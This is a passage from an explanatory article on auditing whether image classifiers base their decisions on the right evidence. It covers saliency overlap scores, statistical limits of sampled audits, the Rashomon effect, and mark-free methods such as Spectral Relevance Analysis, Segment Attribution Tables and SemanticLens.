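| Classifier | Hair | Eyes | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
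| A | 0.1% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 0.2% | 1.3% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

The skin region includes the smaller regions of the face, so nearly every point counts as a hit there and the three classifiers look identical. They differ greatly on the mouth. An auditor who had marked only the mouth would have given classifier B a score of 0.2%, almost the same as the classifier that relied on hair colour, although B had learned from balanced data.

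This also weakens the comparison between the biased and balanced classifiers. Their scores on the mouth were 26.3 points apart, but A and B are 83.8 points apart even though their training data had no hair-colour bias. With only one classifier of each kind, the difference on the mouth could have come from chance in training. The accuracy on the rare combinations, rather than the mouth scores, establishes that the biased classifier relied on hair colour.

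Bang and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such differences to choose a classifier, for instance one that doesn't depend on the mouth if many people will be wearing face masks. But a mask usually covers the nose as well, so classifier B may not suit this use, even though it seems the obvious choice. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may also fail to separate a nose from the mouth just below it. Testing the classifiers on photographs of people wearing masks would be a better basis for the choice than any of these scores.

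### Scores for 195 image classifiers

To find out what affects explanation alignment, Bang and colleagues calculated it for 195 published classifiers, with between 1 million and 200 million learned weights. The images and the rectangles around the objects came from ImageNet. They used plain gradients on every classifier and Grad-CAM on the 150 that contained convolutional layers. The first four rows below come from that group, and the last three are other ImageNet classifiers that they scored separately:

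| Classifier | Saliency method | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Highest point in the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S24 | Plain gradients | 85% | 0.05 | 51% |
| ResNeSt-269e | Plain gradients | 85% | 0.07 | 45% |
| ResMLP-12 | Plain gradients | 78% | 0.13 | 78% |
| MobileNetV3 small | Plain gradients | 63% | 0.13 | 78% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.35 | 68% |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.47 | 88% |
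| RegNetY-1.6GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.57 | 89% |

Mean IoU depended heavily on the saliency method. It ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so the best-aligned classifier under one method could score lower than a mediocre one under the other.

Architecture mattered too, with transformers scoring lower than convolutional networks. But transformers divide an image into square patches before processing it, and plain gradients then tend to highlight rectangular blocks. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores between the two architectures. Keeping the saliency method and cut-off rule the same, as advised earlier, is not enough to make that comparison fair.

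The two overlap measures gave similar rankings of the classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.902 (where 1 would mean identical rankings). Bang and colleagues conclude that either measure can be used to compare models. That seems right for a broad ranking, but a choice between two models can still depend on the measure. ResNeSt-269e, for example, has a higher mean IoU than CaiT-S24 but a lower share of hits. Some of the correlation may come from the mix of architectures, since a group of models with blocky heatmaps could do badly on both measures.

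Explanation alignment was sometimes low for accurate classifiers and high for inaccurate ones. MobileNetV3 small was 22 percentage points less accurate than ResNeSt-269e but scored higher on both measures. Bang and colleagues think the large rectangles in ImageNet probably explain MobileNet's score. They don't report what random highlights would score, so it is hard to tell whether 45% is poor or 78% is good.

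Bang and colleagues also expected classifiers with better explanation alignment to adapt more easily to new material. To test this, they fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal representation of images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, using one labelled example per class. They found no correlation between explanation alignment on ImageNet and accuracy on this task. They point out that CIFAR-100 pictures usually contain a single object, so relying on the background might do little harm. The test also replaced the ImageNet labels with new ones, which would remove any shortcut tied to an old label.

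Reich and colleagues found that, for at least one of their models, badly grounded answers held up worse when conditions changed. But they compared answers within a model, and they changed the test data specifically so that the common answers no longer helped. The ImageNet result doesn't contradict this, but it gives no reason to expect a model with a higher average to do better on new data.

### Does the auditor need to know what the shortcut is?

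According to Bang and colleagues, a major advantage of explanation alignment is that it can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of. Checking accuracy for each combination of hair colour and expression works only if someone already suspects hair colour, whereas explanation alignment requires annotators to mark only the mouth.

The auditor still needs to know what good evidence looks like, and the shortcut has to lie outside the marked region, as both planted cues did. Bang and colleagues put the coloured square away from the digit so that heatmaps could distinguish the two. If they had instead coloured the digits themselves, with every 0 in red and every 1 in orange, a network that relied on colour would have taken its evidence from the digit's own pixels. It could then have scored as high as a network that recognised the shapes.

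They give a similar example themselves, in which every apple in the data is red and a model may recognise apples by colour alone. Its highlights will cover the apple and IoU may be high, but the model will still fail on a green one. Colin and colleagues met the same difficulty with the foxes. To test for reliance on colour, an auditor has to suspect it first, then change the colour of the apples and run the model again.

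A low score doesn't identify the shortcut either. When a smile classifier scores zero on the mouth, someone has to examine the heatmaps to identify hair colour as the likely shortcut, then confirm it by comparing accuracy between groups. An auditor who suspects a specific region can mark it and measure overlap with it, as Bang and colleagues did with the square. The claim that no prior knowledge is needed is therefore true only of the first warning, and only for shortcuts outside the annotated region.

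### What averaging does to errors in the highlights

Saliency methods make mistakes, and Bang and colleagues argue that averaging over many decisions takes care of one-off mistakes. Suppose the score for a decision is

$$A_i = a_i + b + e_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the score that perfectly faithful highlights would get, $b$ is an error that the saliency method makes on every decision, and $e_i$ is a random error that averages zero. Over $N$ independent decisions, the typical size of the random part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. If it is 0.2 for one decision, it is only 0.002 for an average of 10,000.

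The constant error $b$ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so more data only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong number. Examples of this error are the rectangular blocks that plain gradients produce on transformers and the zero importance that Integrated Gradients gives to every pixel that matches its baseline. $b$ also may not cancel when an auditor compares two models, because the same saliency method can make different errors on each.

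Even random mistakes in the highlights can produce a constant error in the score. In the 100-cell image with 40 marked cells, suppose the model uses exactly those 40 and the saliency method gets each cell wrong with a probability of 10%. On average it will highlight 36 of the marked cells and six of the others, which gives an IoU of about 36/46 = 0.78. Faithful highlights would score 1. Since no score can exceed 1, mistakes can only lower the score, and the average stays near 0.78 however many images the auditor adds. If another model's heatmaps have more random mistakes, its evidence will look worse even if it is just as good.

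### Different models with the same average

Even with perfect highlights, an average doesn't show how scores vary between decisions. For example, a model with an IoU of 0.4 on every decision has the same explanation alignment, 0.4, as a model with an IoU of 0.8 on half of its decisions and 0 on the rest.

| | Always 0.4 | Half 0.8, half 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decisions with an IoU of at least 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
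| Decisions with no overlap at all | 0% | 50% |

The first model's scores might come from rectangles that are larger than the evidence needed. The second model seems to work in two different ways, and an auditor would want to know what the decisions with no overlap have in common. They might all come from one hospital. A chart of all the scores would show the difference between the models, and averages for each hospital or type of patient would show which groups to examine.

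Explanation alignment also combines right and wrong answers. If a model's accuracy is $a$ and its share of pointing-game hits is $h$, the share of decisions with both a right answer and a hit can be anywhere between

$$\max(0,\; a + h - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(a,\; h) .$$

For MobileNetV3 small, with an accuracy of 63% and hits in 78% of images, the share of images with both the right answer and the right evidence could be anywhere from 41% to 63%. About a third of its right answers would lack the right evidence at the lower end of that range, and none would at the upper end. Reporting the average next to accuracy, as Bang and colleagues recommend, doesn't show where in the range the model falls. The auditor needs the four-cell table of right and wrong answers with right and wrong evidence, and the data for it are already available by the time someone calculates the average.

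### How much can a clean sample rule out?

A rare shortcut has little effect on an average score. If a model relies on the wrong evidence in 2% of its decisions, its share of pointing-game hits falls by at most two percentage points. A drop that small would be impossible to notice among smile classifiers whose scores on the mouth range from 0.2% to 84.0%. For rare failures, it makes more sense to look for individual cases.

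If the auditor examines $n$ decisions and finds no failure, the model may still fail occasionally. Let $p$ be the true share of faulty decisions. The chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this value the upper 95% confidence bound. As an illustration:

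| Decisions examined, all sound | Upper bound on the share of faulty decisions |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A dermatologist who checked 30 heatmaps and found no faults could not rule out that the model gets nearly one decision in ten wrong in this way. Even if 3,000 cases were checked and none had a fault, a clinic that uses the model 100,000 times a year might still get 100 faulty decisions. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million annotated cases.

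The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty decision in the sample. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$, or $3.75/n$. When the highlights cover a red apple, the auditor may have almost no chance of noticing a fault, so a clean sample of any size would provide almost no evidence about whether the model uses that shortcut.

The formula applies only to random samples, so it can't be used on a sample of the decisions with the lowest overlap, though reviewing those is a sensible way to find failures. The bound also has to be calculated separately for each group of patients. If a clean random sample of 3,000 includes 30 children, the bound for children is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for patients overall.

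### When most of the flags are false

Instead of examining a sample by hand, an auditor can have a program flag every decision whose evidence looks wrong and then count the flags. This goes badly if faulty decisions are rare. As an illustration, suppose 2% of a model's decisions rest on the wrong evidence. The sorting program flags 80% of those, but it also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 decisions:

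| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The program flags 11.4% of the decisions, nearly six times the true share of faulty ones, and 980 of the 1,140 flags (86%) are false. It would be badly wrong to report that the model "uses the wrong evidence in 11.4% of cases", even though the program classifies both faulty and sound decisions reasonably well.

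The false-flag rate can be higher than 10%. The pointing game would have flagged 30% of the decisions by the sound digit network. At a 30% rate, the program in this example would flag 31% of all decisions, and about 95% of the flags would be false.

If the auditor knows how often the program makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to work backwards. With $f$ for the share of decisions flagged, $s$ for the share of faulty decisions that the program catches and $q$ for the share of sound decisions that it wrongly flags, the true share of faulty decisions is

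$$\frac{f - q}{s - q} = \frac{0.114 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.02 .$$

But the correction is very sensitive to $q$. Assuming that $q$ is 9% gives an answer of 3.4%, and assuming 11% gives 0.6%. To measure $q$ precisely, the auditor needs many decisions that are known to be sound, which are not available for most real models. Models with planted shortcuts can supply such decisions, but the program may make different mistakes on those decisions.

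Comparing two models by their flags has the same weakness. If 1% of one model's decisions were faulty and 2% of the other's, the program would flag 10.7% of the first model's decisions and 11.4% of the second's. A separate sample of 10,000 decisions from each model would not reliably show which was better. If the program's false-flag rate were one percentage point higher on the better model, the ranking would be reversed.

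Flags are much more useful for deciding what to examine next. In the example, 14% of the flagged decisions are faulty, compared with 2% of all decisions and 0.5% of those the program didn't flag. A person who reviews only the 1,140 flagged decisions will see 160 of the 200 faulty ones while doing about a ninth of the work of reviewing everything.

### Equally accurate models can use different evidence

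The three smile classifiers are an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. This is a problem for audits because the audited model is often not the one in use a year later. The developers may have retrained it or replaced it with another that is just as accurate.

To test whether models that give the same answer rely on the same evidence, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets, such as medical and credit records. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. For cases where all five gave the same answer, Thackshanaramana used SHAP to rank the features by importance for each model and compared every pair of rankings. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5,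 which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement.

In one example, a tree-based model and logistic regression both rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. The most important feature was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for logistic regression. An auditor's approval of one model's evidence would not have applied to the other.

Agreement was higher between two tree-based models (a mean correlation of 0.68) than between a tree-based model and logistic regression (0.42). Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement. To rule out chance in training, Thackshanaramana retrained one kind of tree-based model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and got identical rankings. But that kind of model makes no random choices under its usual settings, so a new seed would probably produce the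 same model. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks of the same type still disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time.

These figures come from a single-author preprint, and the models were only roughly equal in accuracy, averaging from 79% to 83%. Much of the disagreement may also come from SHAP. When Thackshanaramana repeated part of the study with LIME, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The result is good evidence that the same answers don't guarantee the same explanations, but the 35.4% shouldn't be applied to image classifiers.

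Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, come closer to the situation in an image audit. They trained sets of 100 networks with the same architecture on the same pictures and varied only random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, the average accuracy was about 86% and most networks were within half a percentage point of it. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different answers. (With so many networks, a single dissenter is enough to count.)

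They then took pairs of networks that gave the same answer for an image and measured how many of the most important pixels their heatmaps shared. The heatmaps still differed with each of four saliency methods. Apicella and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the networks work differently inside, since heatmaps are only indirect evidence of that. But they conclude that equally accurate networks are not always interchangeable, and recommend comparing their answers and heatmaps before substituting one for another.

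Part of the reason is that data often contains the same information twice. A person's income and their ratio of debt to income tend to move together, so a credit model can do equally well by relying on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a short proof in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking of the features that is faithful to each model must put income first for one and the ratio first for the other, so it changes with retraining. A ranking that doesn't change must either be wrong about one of the models or rank the two features as tied.

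A preprint by independent researchers reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its survey needs confirmation, but its proof is simple enough to check by hand. It proposes averaging the importance numbers from 25 or more models. The average is stable, but it describes the whole group of models. If a bank used only one of them and explained its decisions with the average, the reasons it gave customers might not apply to the model that turned them down.

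*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models designed to be easy to explain: even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Better highlights therefore won't make an audit of one model apply to the others. The human annotations can be reused, though, so repeating the audit on each new version takes little more than computing time. A developer who wants to make a claim about a training method, not just one model, should train several models and report the range of their scores. For the smile classifiers, that range would have been far more informative than any one of the three results.

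### Totals describe the test data

The total also depends on the mix of cases in the test data. Suppose a skin classifier relies on the wrong evidence in 1% of photographs taken with a clinic's camera and 30% of those taken with a phone. If 2% of the test photographs come from phones, the overall share of faulty decisions is about 1.6%. In an app where half the photographs come from phones, it would be 15.5%, even though the model behaves the same way on each kind of photograph.

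An auditor who has kept separate results for each kind of photograph can easily recalculate the total for the new mix, which is another reason to report results by group. But recalculation can't cover a kind of photograph that was missing from the test data, and neither can the $3/n$ bound, which applies only to the conditions the sample came from. The biased smile classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 66.2% when the only change was how often each hair colour went with a smile. A clinic that buys a new camera or starts to see a different group of patients needs annotated photographs from the new conditions before it can rely on the old result.

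## Can a whole model be audited without a human marking every case?

An overlap score needs a person to mark the evidence in every case. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, call hand-drawn masks (outlines of the relevant region) labour-intensive and costly, but they give no time or price. Suppose that marking one image takes a minute. One person would need 167 hours to mark 10,000 images, or about four weeks of full-time work. If three people mark each image, so that the auditor can see where they disagree, the total is 500 hours. If each of the three takes five minutes an image, the total rises to 2,500 hours. For X-rays or skin lesions, specialists have to do the marking.

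An auditor can avoid marking every case by hand by having another model draw the marks, or by having a person check a summary of the audited model's evidence without using marks.

### Having other models draw the marks

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines regions in many kinds of picture but doesn't name them by default, so an auditor wouldn't know which outline was the dog. Other models, such as DINO-X, take a word like "mane" and outline whatever matches it. An auditor could enter the word "lesion" and get 10,000 outlines using only computing time. Like hand-drawn outlines of objects, these would leave out useful context, such as the ice rink around a puck.

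Vision-language models can also propose relevant regions. Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, an undergraduate honours thesis, uses them in a training method called Right for the Right Regions. For a photograph of a bird, it works as follows:

1. A person lists words for the object ("bird") and for things that often surround it, such as water and vegetation.
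2. A program puts each word into a fixed phrase, "a clean origami of bird". (The wording is odd, but the tool's designers report that it works well.)
3. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, compares the photograph with each phrase, and Grad-CAM shows which parts of the photograph produced the match.
4. A second image network helps to fill out this rough map so that it covers more of the bird.

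The classifier then trains on the correct labels, with a penalty when its heatmap differs from the finished map. Yang tested the method on landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water. In the hardest version, every bird in the training images had the matching background, while the test images included all four combinations of bird and background. The table compares five ways of training the same kind of network. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations.

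| Training method | Highest point on the bird | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 40.3% |
| Extra weight for the rarer bird type | 59.3% | 32.9% |
| AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on images the network got wrong | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| GALS, an earlier method that also uses maps from a vision-language model | 59.3% | 57.2% |
| Right for the Right Regions | 74.7% | 84.8% |

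When Gao and colleagues trained a model on human outlines, its heatmaps improved but its accuracy hardly changed. Here the accuracy on the worst combination more than doubled, so the training must have changed what the network used, and the machine-made maps must have contained useful information. But a higher share of hits does not guarantee a more reliable network, since the methods in the second and third rows raised that share by 13 to 15 points without improving reliability.

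Using such maps as the standard in an audit is riskier than training on them. The maps come from a saliency method applied to CLIP, so the auditor would be comparing one model's heatmap with another's. If both models associate waterbirds with water, the heatmaps will match and the auditor will accept the shortcut as good evidence. This worry is realistic because when Yang used CLIP to classify the birds, it got only 43.8% on the worst combination of bird and background, and the highest point of its heatmap fell on the bird in 32.0% of the images. CLIP may not have learned which species count as waterbirds, so this doesn't prove that it relied on the background. But Yang acknowledges that a classifier may inherit the errors of the model that produces its maps.

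### How much do bad marks matter?

Hong and colleagues argue that poor masks harm training. They found that SAM's masks could be fragmented, nearly empty or in the wrong place, for example outlining the surroundings instead of the dogs. They built their own "masker", a small network that learns to mark the relevant region, and compared it with SAM.

In one test, they blurred everything outside the mask and ran five trained classifiers on the results. All five were more accurate with the masker's masks than with SAM's, which suggests that SAM's masks had removed more of what the classifiers needed. But they masked only the test images, so the result doesn't show how the masks would affect training.

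In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on eight collections of photographs, with and without a penalty for heatmaps that differed from SAM's masks. The penalty lowered accuracy on six of the eight, for example from 80.3% to 77.7% on a collection called LabelMe, and raised it on the other two. The paper nonetheless describes SAM's masks as an improvement over no masks. The researchers also tried using each pixel's brightness as the mask, regardless of what the picture showed, and got higher accuracy than with SAM's masks on six of the eight collections. Either SAM's masks were hardly more informative than brightness, or many of these differences are noise. Noise is hard to rule out because the results include no spread across training runs.

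In Yang's results, by contrast, reversing 15% of the maps, so that they marked the background instead of the bird, lowered the accuracy on the worst combination only from 84.8% to 84.0%. The two findings are compatible if the type of error matters. A classifier learns what most of its maps have in common, so scattered mistakes have little effect, but it will learn a mistake that recurs in most maps.

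Errors that barely affect training can still ruin an audit of single decisions. In the previous section's example, 200 of 10,000 decisions rested on the wrong evidence. An otherwise perfect audit with 15% of its marks reversed would flag 1,470 sound decisions and 170 faulty ones, so about 90% of its flags would be false.

The masker wouldn't make a good standard either, even though training with it raised accuracy on six of the eight collections. It learns alongside the classifier. If $f_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, $x$ the image and $M$ the mask, the masker tries to bring

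$$f_y(\text{inside } M) - f_y(\text{outside } M)$$

as close to 1 as possible. If the classifier recognises wolves by snow, the masker does best by marking the snow. The highlights and the mask would then agree almost perfectly about the wrong evidence. An auditor needs marks from a source that has had no contact with the model under audit.

People still have to check machine-made marks, but checking a sample may be enough. If someone checks 300 random marks and finds no errors, the $3/n$ rule from the previous section puts the true error rate below about 1%. The auditor should also check the cases in which the marking model might share the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

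### Grouping the heatmaps

An auditor can also leave out the marks and look for patterns in the heatmaps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) It has four steps:

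1. Make a heatmap with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Pick out the clearly separate groups and show them to a person.

Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as a network in which similar ones are linked. In its simplest form, $W$ is a table of the similarity between each pair of heatmaps, and $D$ is a diagonal table with each heatmap's total similarity to all the others. The number of eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ at or near zero is the number of groups with few links between them. Suppose there are five heatmaps, in one set of three and one set of two, with similarities of 1 within each set and 0 between them. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. Real heatmaps give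 less tidy eigenvalues, but the number before a large jump still indicates the number of groups.

The best-known example is an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors instead of a neural network. It recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, about as well as a neural network did. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text naming the photograph's source, and LRP attributed the classifier's "horse" predictions on these pictures largely to the tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

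Spectral Relevance Analysis sorted the classifier's heatmaps for horses into four groups:

- the horse and its rider
- the source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- the source tag in wide pictures

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so this shows that the method can recover a known shortcut. A result for aeroplanes is better evidence that it can find a new one. The neural network accepted only square images, so a program had padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes showed unusually clear groups, and the heatmaps in one group highlighted the padding. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's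 output.

This is impressive for a method that needs no human marks and no list of suspected problems. A person still has to recognise what each group has in common, which may be as hard as it was with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment. The grouping also doesn't show whether the model's reasons are right. Hurdles are a reasonable clue to a horse at a show but a poor one in a field, so someone has to decide which setting matters.

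The method compares heatmaps by position, which is why the tag produced two groups instead of one. If each heatmap had only four cells, a tag at the top left would give (1, 0, 0, 0), a tag at the top right (0, 1, 0, 0), and a hurdle at the bottom right (0, 0, 0, 1). The distance between any two of these is √2, so the clustering step treats the two tags as no more alike than a tag and a hurdle. If a fifth of the images have a tag and it can be in any corner, the tag may produce four groups, each with only 5% of the images, and groups that small are easy to overlook. Conversely, a tag and a hoof in the same corner may end up in one group.

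### Adding up importance by named part

If the auditor knows what the tag looks like, its position doesn't have to matter. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) finds an artefact's pixels, $A$, in each image and averages their importance:

$$m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. The average of $m$ over a test set measures the artefact's influence on the model. Because the size of $r_i$ depends on the saliency method, Pfau and colleagues also suggest a version that uses only ranks. It takes the most important pixels in each image and counts the share that lie on the artefact. This is saliency coverage (SC) with the artefact marked instead of the object.

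Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that the method measures only the artefact the auditor chose, using a segmentation model trained to find it. They add that the result is hard to interpret alone, since a score of 15 for ink markings on skin means little until the auditor knows the score for the lesion.

Their own method, Segment Attribution Tables, therefore scores many parts at once. A segmentation model such as DINO-X finds each named part, and the table gets one row per part. For part $i$ with $Z_i$ pixels, the score is

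$$|\bar{a}_i| = \left| \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{p \in \text{part } i} r_p \right| .$$

The average comes before the absolute value, so a part whose pixels count equally for and against the label scores zero.

Averaging importance per pixel favours small parts. Suppose a watermark has 50 pixels with an importance of 2 each, and a horse's body has 5,000 pixels with 0.5 each. The watermark scores four times higher than the body, although its total importance is only 100 and the body's is 2,500. The tables also record each part's size and total importance, and an auditor should check both before concluding that the model relies on a watermark.

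Combining the tables for many images also requires deciding how to treat parts that are missing from some images. Suppose a tag appears in 20 of 100 images and scores 0.05 in each, while the mane appears in all 100 and scores 0.02. The tag ranks first if each part is averaged only over the images that contain it (0.05 against 0.02), but the mane ranks first if a missing part counts as zero (0.02 against 0.01). The first average is better for finding rare shortcuts, and the second for describing the model's usual behaviour.

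To test the method, Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra training images with a watermark, then made tables for a test set in which every image had one. The watermark clearly stood out once 15% of the zebra training images had it. At 25%, it had an average rank of about 2.3 among the twelve parts, but accuracy on test images with and without watermarks still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the share rose further, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew to 50 points. By then the networks were answering "zebra" for every image with a watermark and "horse" for the rest.

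The table therefore gives an earlier warning than accuracy does, but it is a poor measure of the danger, because the rank was nearly the same whether the model relied on the shortcut slightly or completely. The test was also easier than a real audit, because every test image had a watermark and the researchers knew to look for one. They replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of parts. An auditor who hadn't thought of watermarks would have had no row for them. For other tests, ChatGPT suggested twelve parts for each kind of object, and the researchers removed the ones that were too abstract or hard to detect. Such a list would probably include a horse's mane but not a source tag. Adding a row for all the importance outside the named parts would at least show that something was missing.

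The result also depends on how well the segmentation model finds each part. In the version that counts missing parts as zero, parts that DINO-X detects more often tend to rank higher, whatever the classifier does.

The tables were more informative about a model trained on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, almost always in a typical setting. Hinns and Martens compared it with a model trained on more varied settings, making one table per activity for each model. The person was the most important part in only one of the six tables. In all three activities, the person mattered more to the model trained on more varied settings, as one would hope.

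An earlier method by Hinns and Martens, counterfactual frequency tables, tests the model more directly. It alters one named part of an image at a time, runs the model again and counts how often altering each part changes the answer. A high count for "watermark" is stronger evidence than a high importance number, because altering the watermark did change the answer. But the method needs many more runs, gives no result for images where no alteration changes the answer, and depends on realistic edits. Hinns and Martens report that simple blurring often works poorly with large modern models. An auditor could use importance numbers to find suspicious parts, then edits to test them.

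### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

None of these methods can tell whether a model recognises an apple by its shape or its colour, since both are in the same place. For that, the auditor has to look at what the model represents internally. The TCAV method, which Adebayo and colleagues tested on planted artefacts, does this with concept activation vectors. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, $h$. The auditor collects some images that show a concept, such as redness, and some that don't, then fits a linear classifier to separate their lists. The direction from "not red" to "red" is the concept activation vector, $v$. If $s_c$ is the score for label $c$, then

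$$\nabla s_c(h) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the score would rise if the layer's numbers moved slightly towards "red". A positive value for most apples suggests that redness counts in favour of "apple".

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's own components instead of from concepts that someone has to think of. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. A model like CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, $\vartheta$, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the average of these lists describes the neuron. Since CLIP does the same for text, an auditor can type "palm tree" and find the neurons that match.

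For an audit, a person writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. Each neuron $k$ gets a score for each list:

$$a_k = \max_{\text{concepts } j} \left[ \text{sim}(\vartheta_j, \vartheta_k) - \text{sim}(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \right],$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\vartheta_0$ represents an empty text. A neuron with a score above zero for the spurious list is suspicious if it also contributes to the label. A neuron that matches neither list goes to a person for inspection, and this gives the method a chance of finding shortcuts that nobody suspected.

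Dreyer and colleagues audited how ResNet50v2, a widely used ImageNet network, recognises an ox. The valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some important neurons matched nothing on the initial list of concepts, and the researchers linked them to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in the dataset's pictures of oxen. They then generated pictures with suspicious features but no ox. Real ox photographs almost always got a higher "ox" score than generated pictures containing only a person, a palm tree or a cart (an AUROC above 0.98). When the generated pictures contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.

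This follow-up is the most useful part of the audit because it shows how much the neurons matter. A palm tree alone was nearly harmless, although the network had a neuron for it. The test doesn't show whether the network would miss an ox in an unfamiliar setting. Checking that would require pictures of oxen without carts or palm trees.

They also examined 26 other kinds of object and found spurious or background concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". But a network has so many neurons that a few background ones will probably contribute to almost any label. Without a follow-up like the one for the ox, we can't tell how many of the 26 have a harmful shortcut.

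Dreyer and colleagues describe the method as working without human input, though people still have to choose the concepts and inspect the neurons that match none of them. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. The descriptions come from a model like CLIP, whose mistakes and biases can affect the audit.

### Comparing the model's confusions with human categories

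In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) test whether a model groups concepts as people do. Their method starts from an existing hierarchy of concepts, in which "oak" and "maple" belong to "tree", and adds up the model's probabilities at each level. This gives a way to measure how serious a mistake is, so that confusing an oak with a maple counts as a smaller mistake than confusing an elephant with a mushroom. The method uses no highlights, unlike the eight Shared Interest categories, which also came from work Boggust led.

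The measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. The "abstraction match" is the average fall in entropy from the specific level to the general one. Here are three predictions, each with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%:

| Labels, in order of probability | Entropy over specific labels | Entropy over general groups | Reduction |
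|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| Three unrelated things | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

The second row shows how much the reduction depends on the hierarchy. Biologists put sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with mammals, but all three look alike in a small photograph. A hierarchy based on appearance would give a reduction of 100%.

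Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a network that was 67.7% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures sorted into 100 classes and 20 general groups. In nearly half of its decisions, the network concentrated its probability on one class or one general group, and these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts, and these accounted for half of its mistakes. Those figures imply error rates of about 12% for the first group of decisions and 65% for the second. The spread of a model's probabilities is therefore a good warning of errors, as confidence was in the X-ray audits, but showing what the hierarchy adds would require a comparison with confidence alone.

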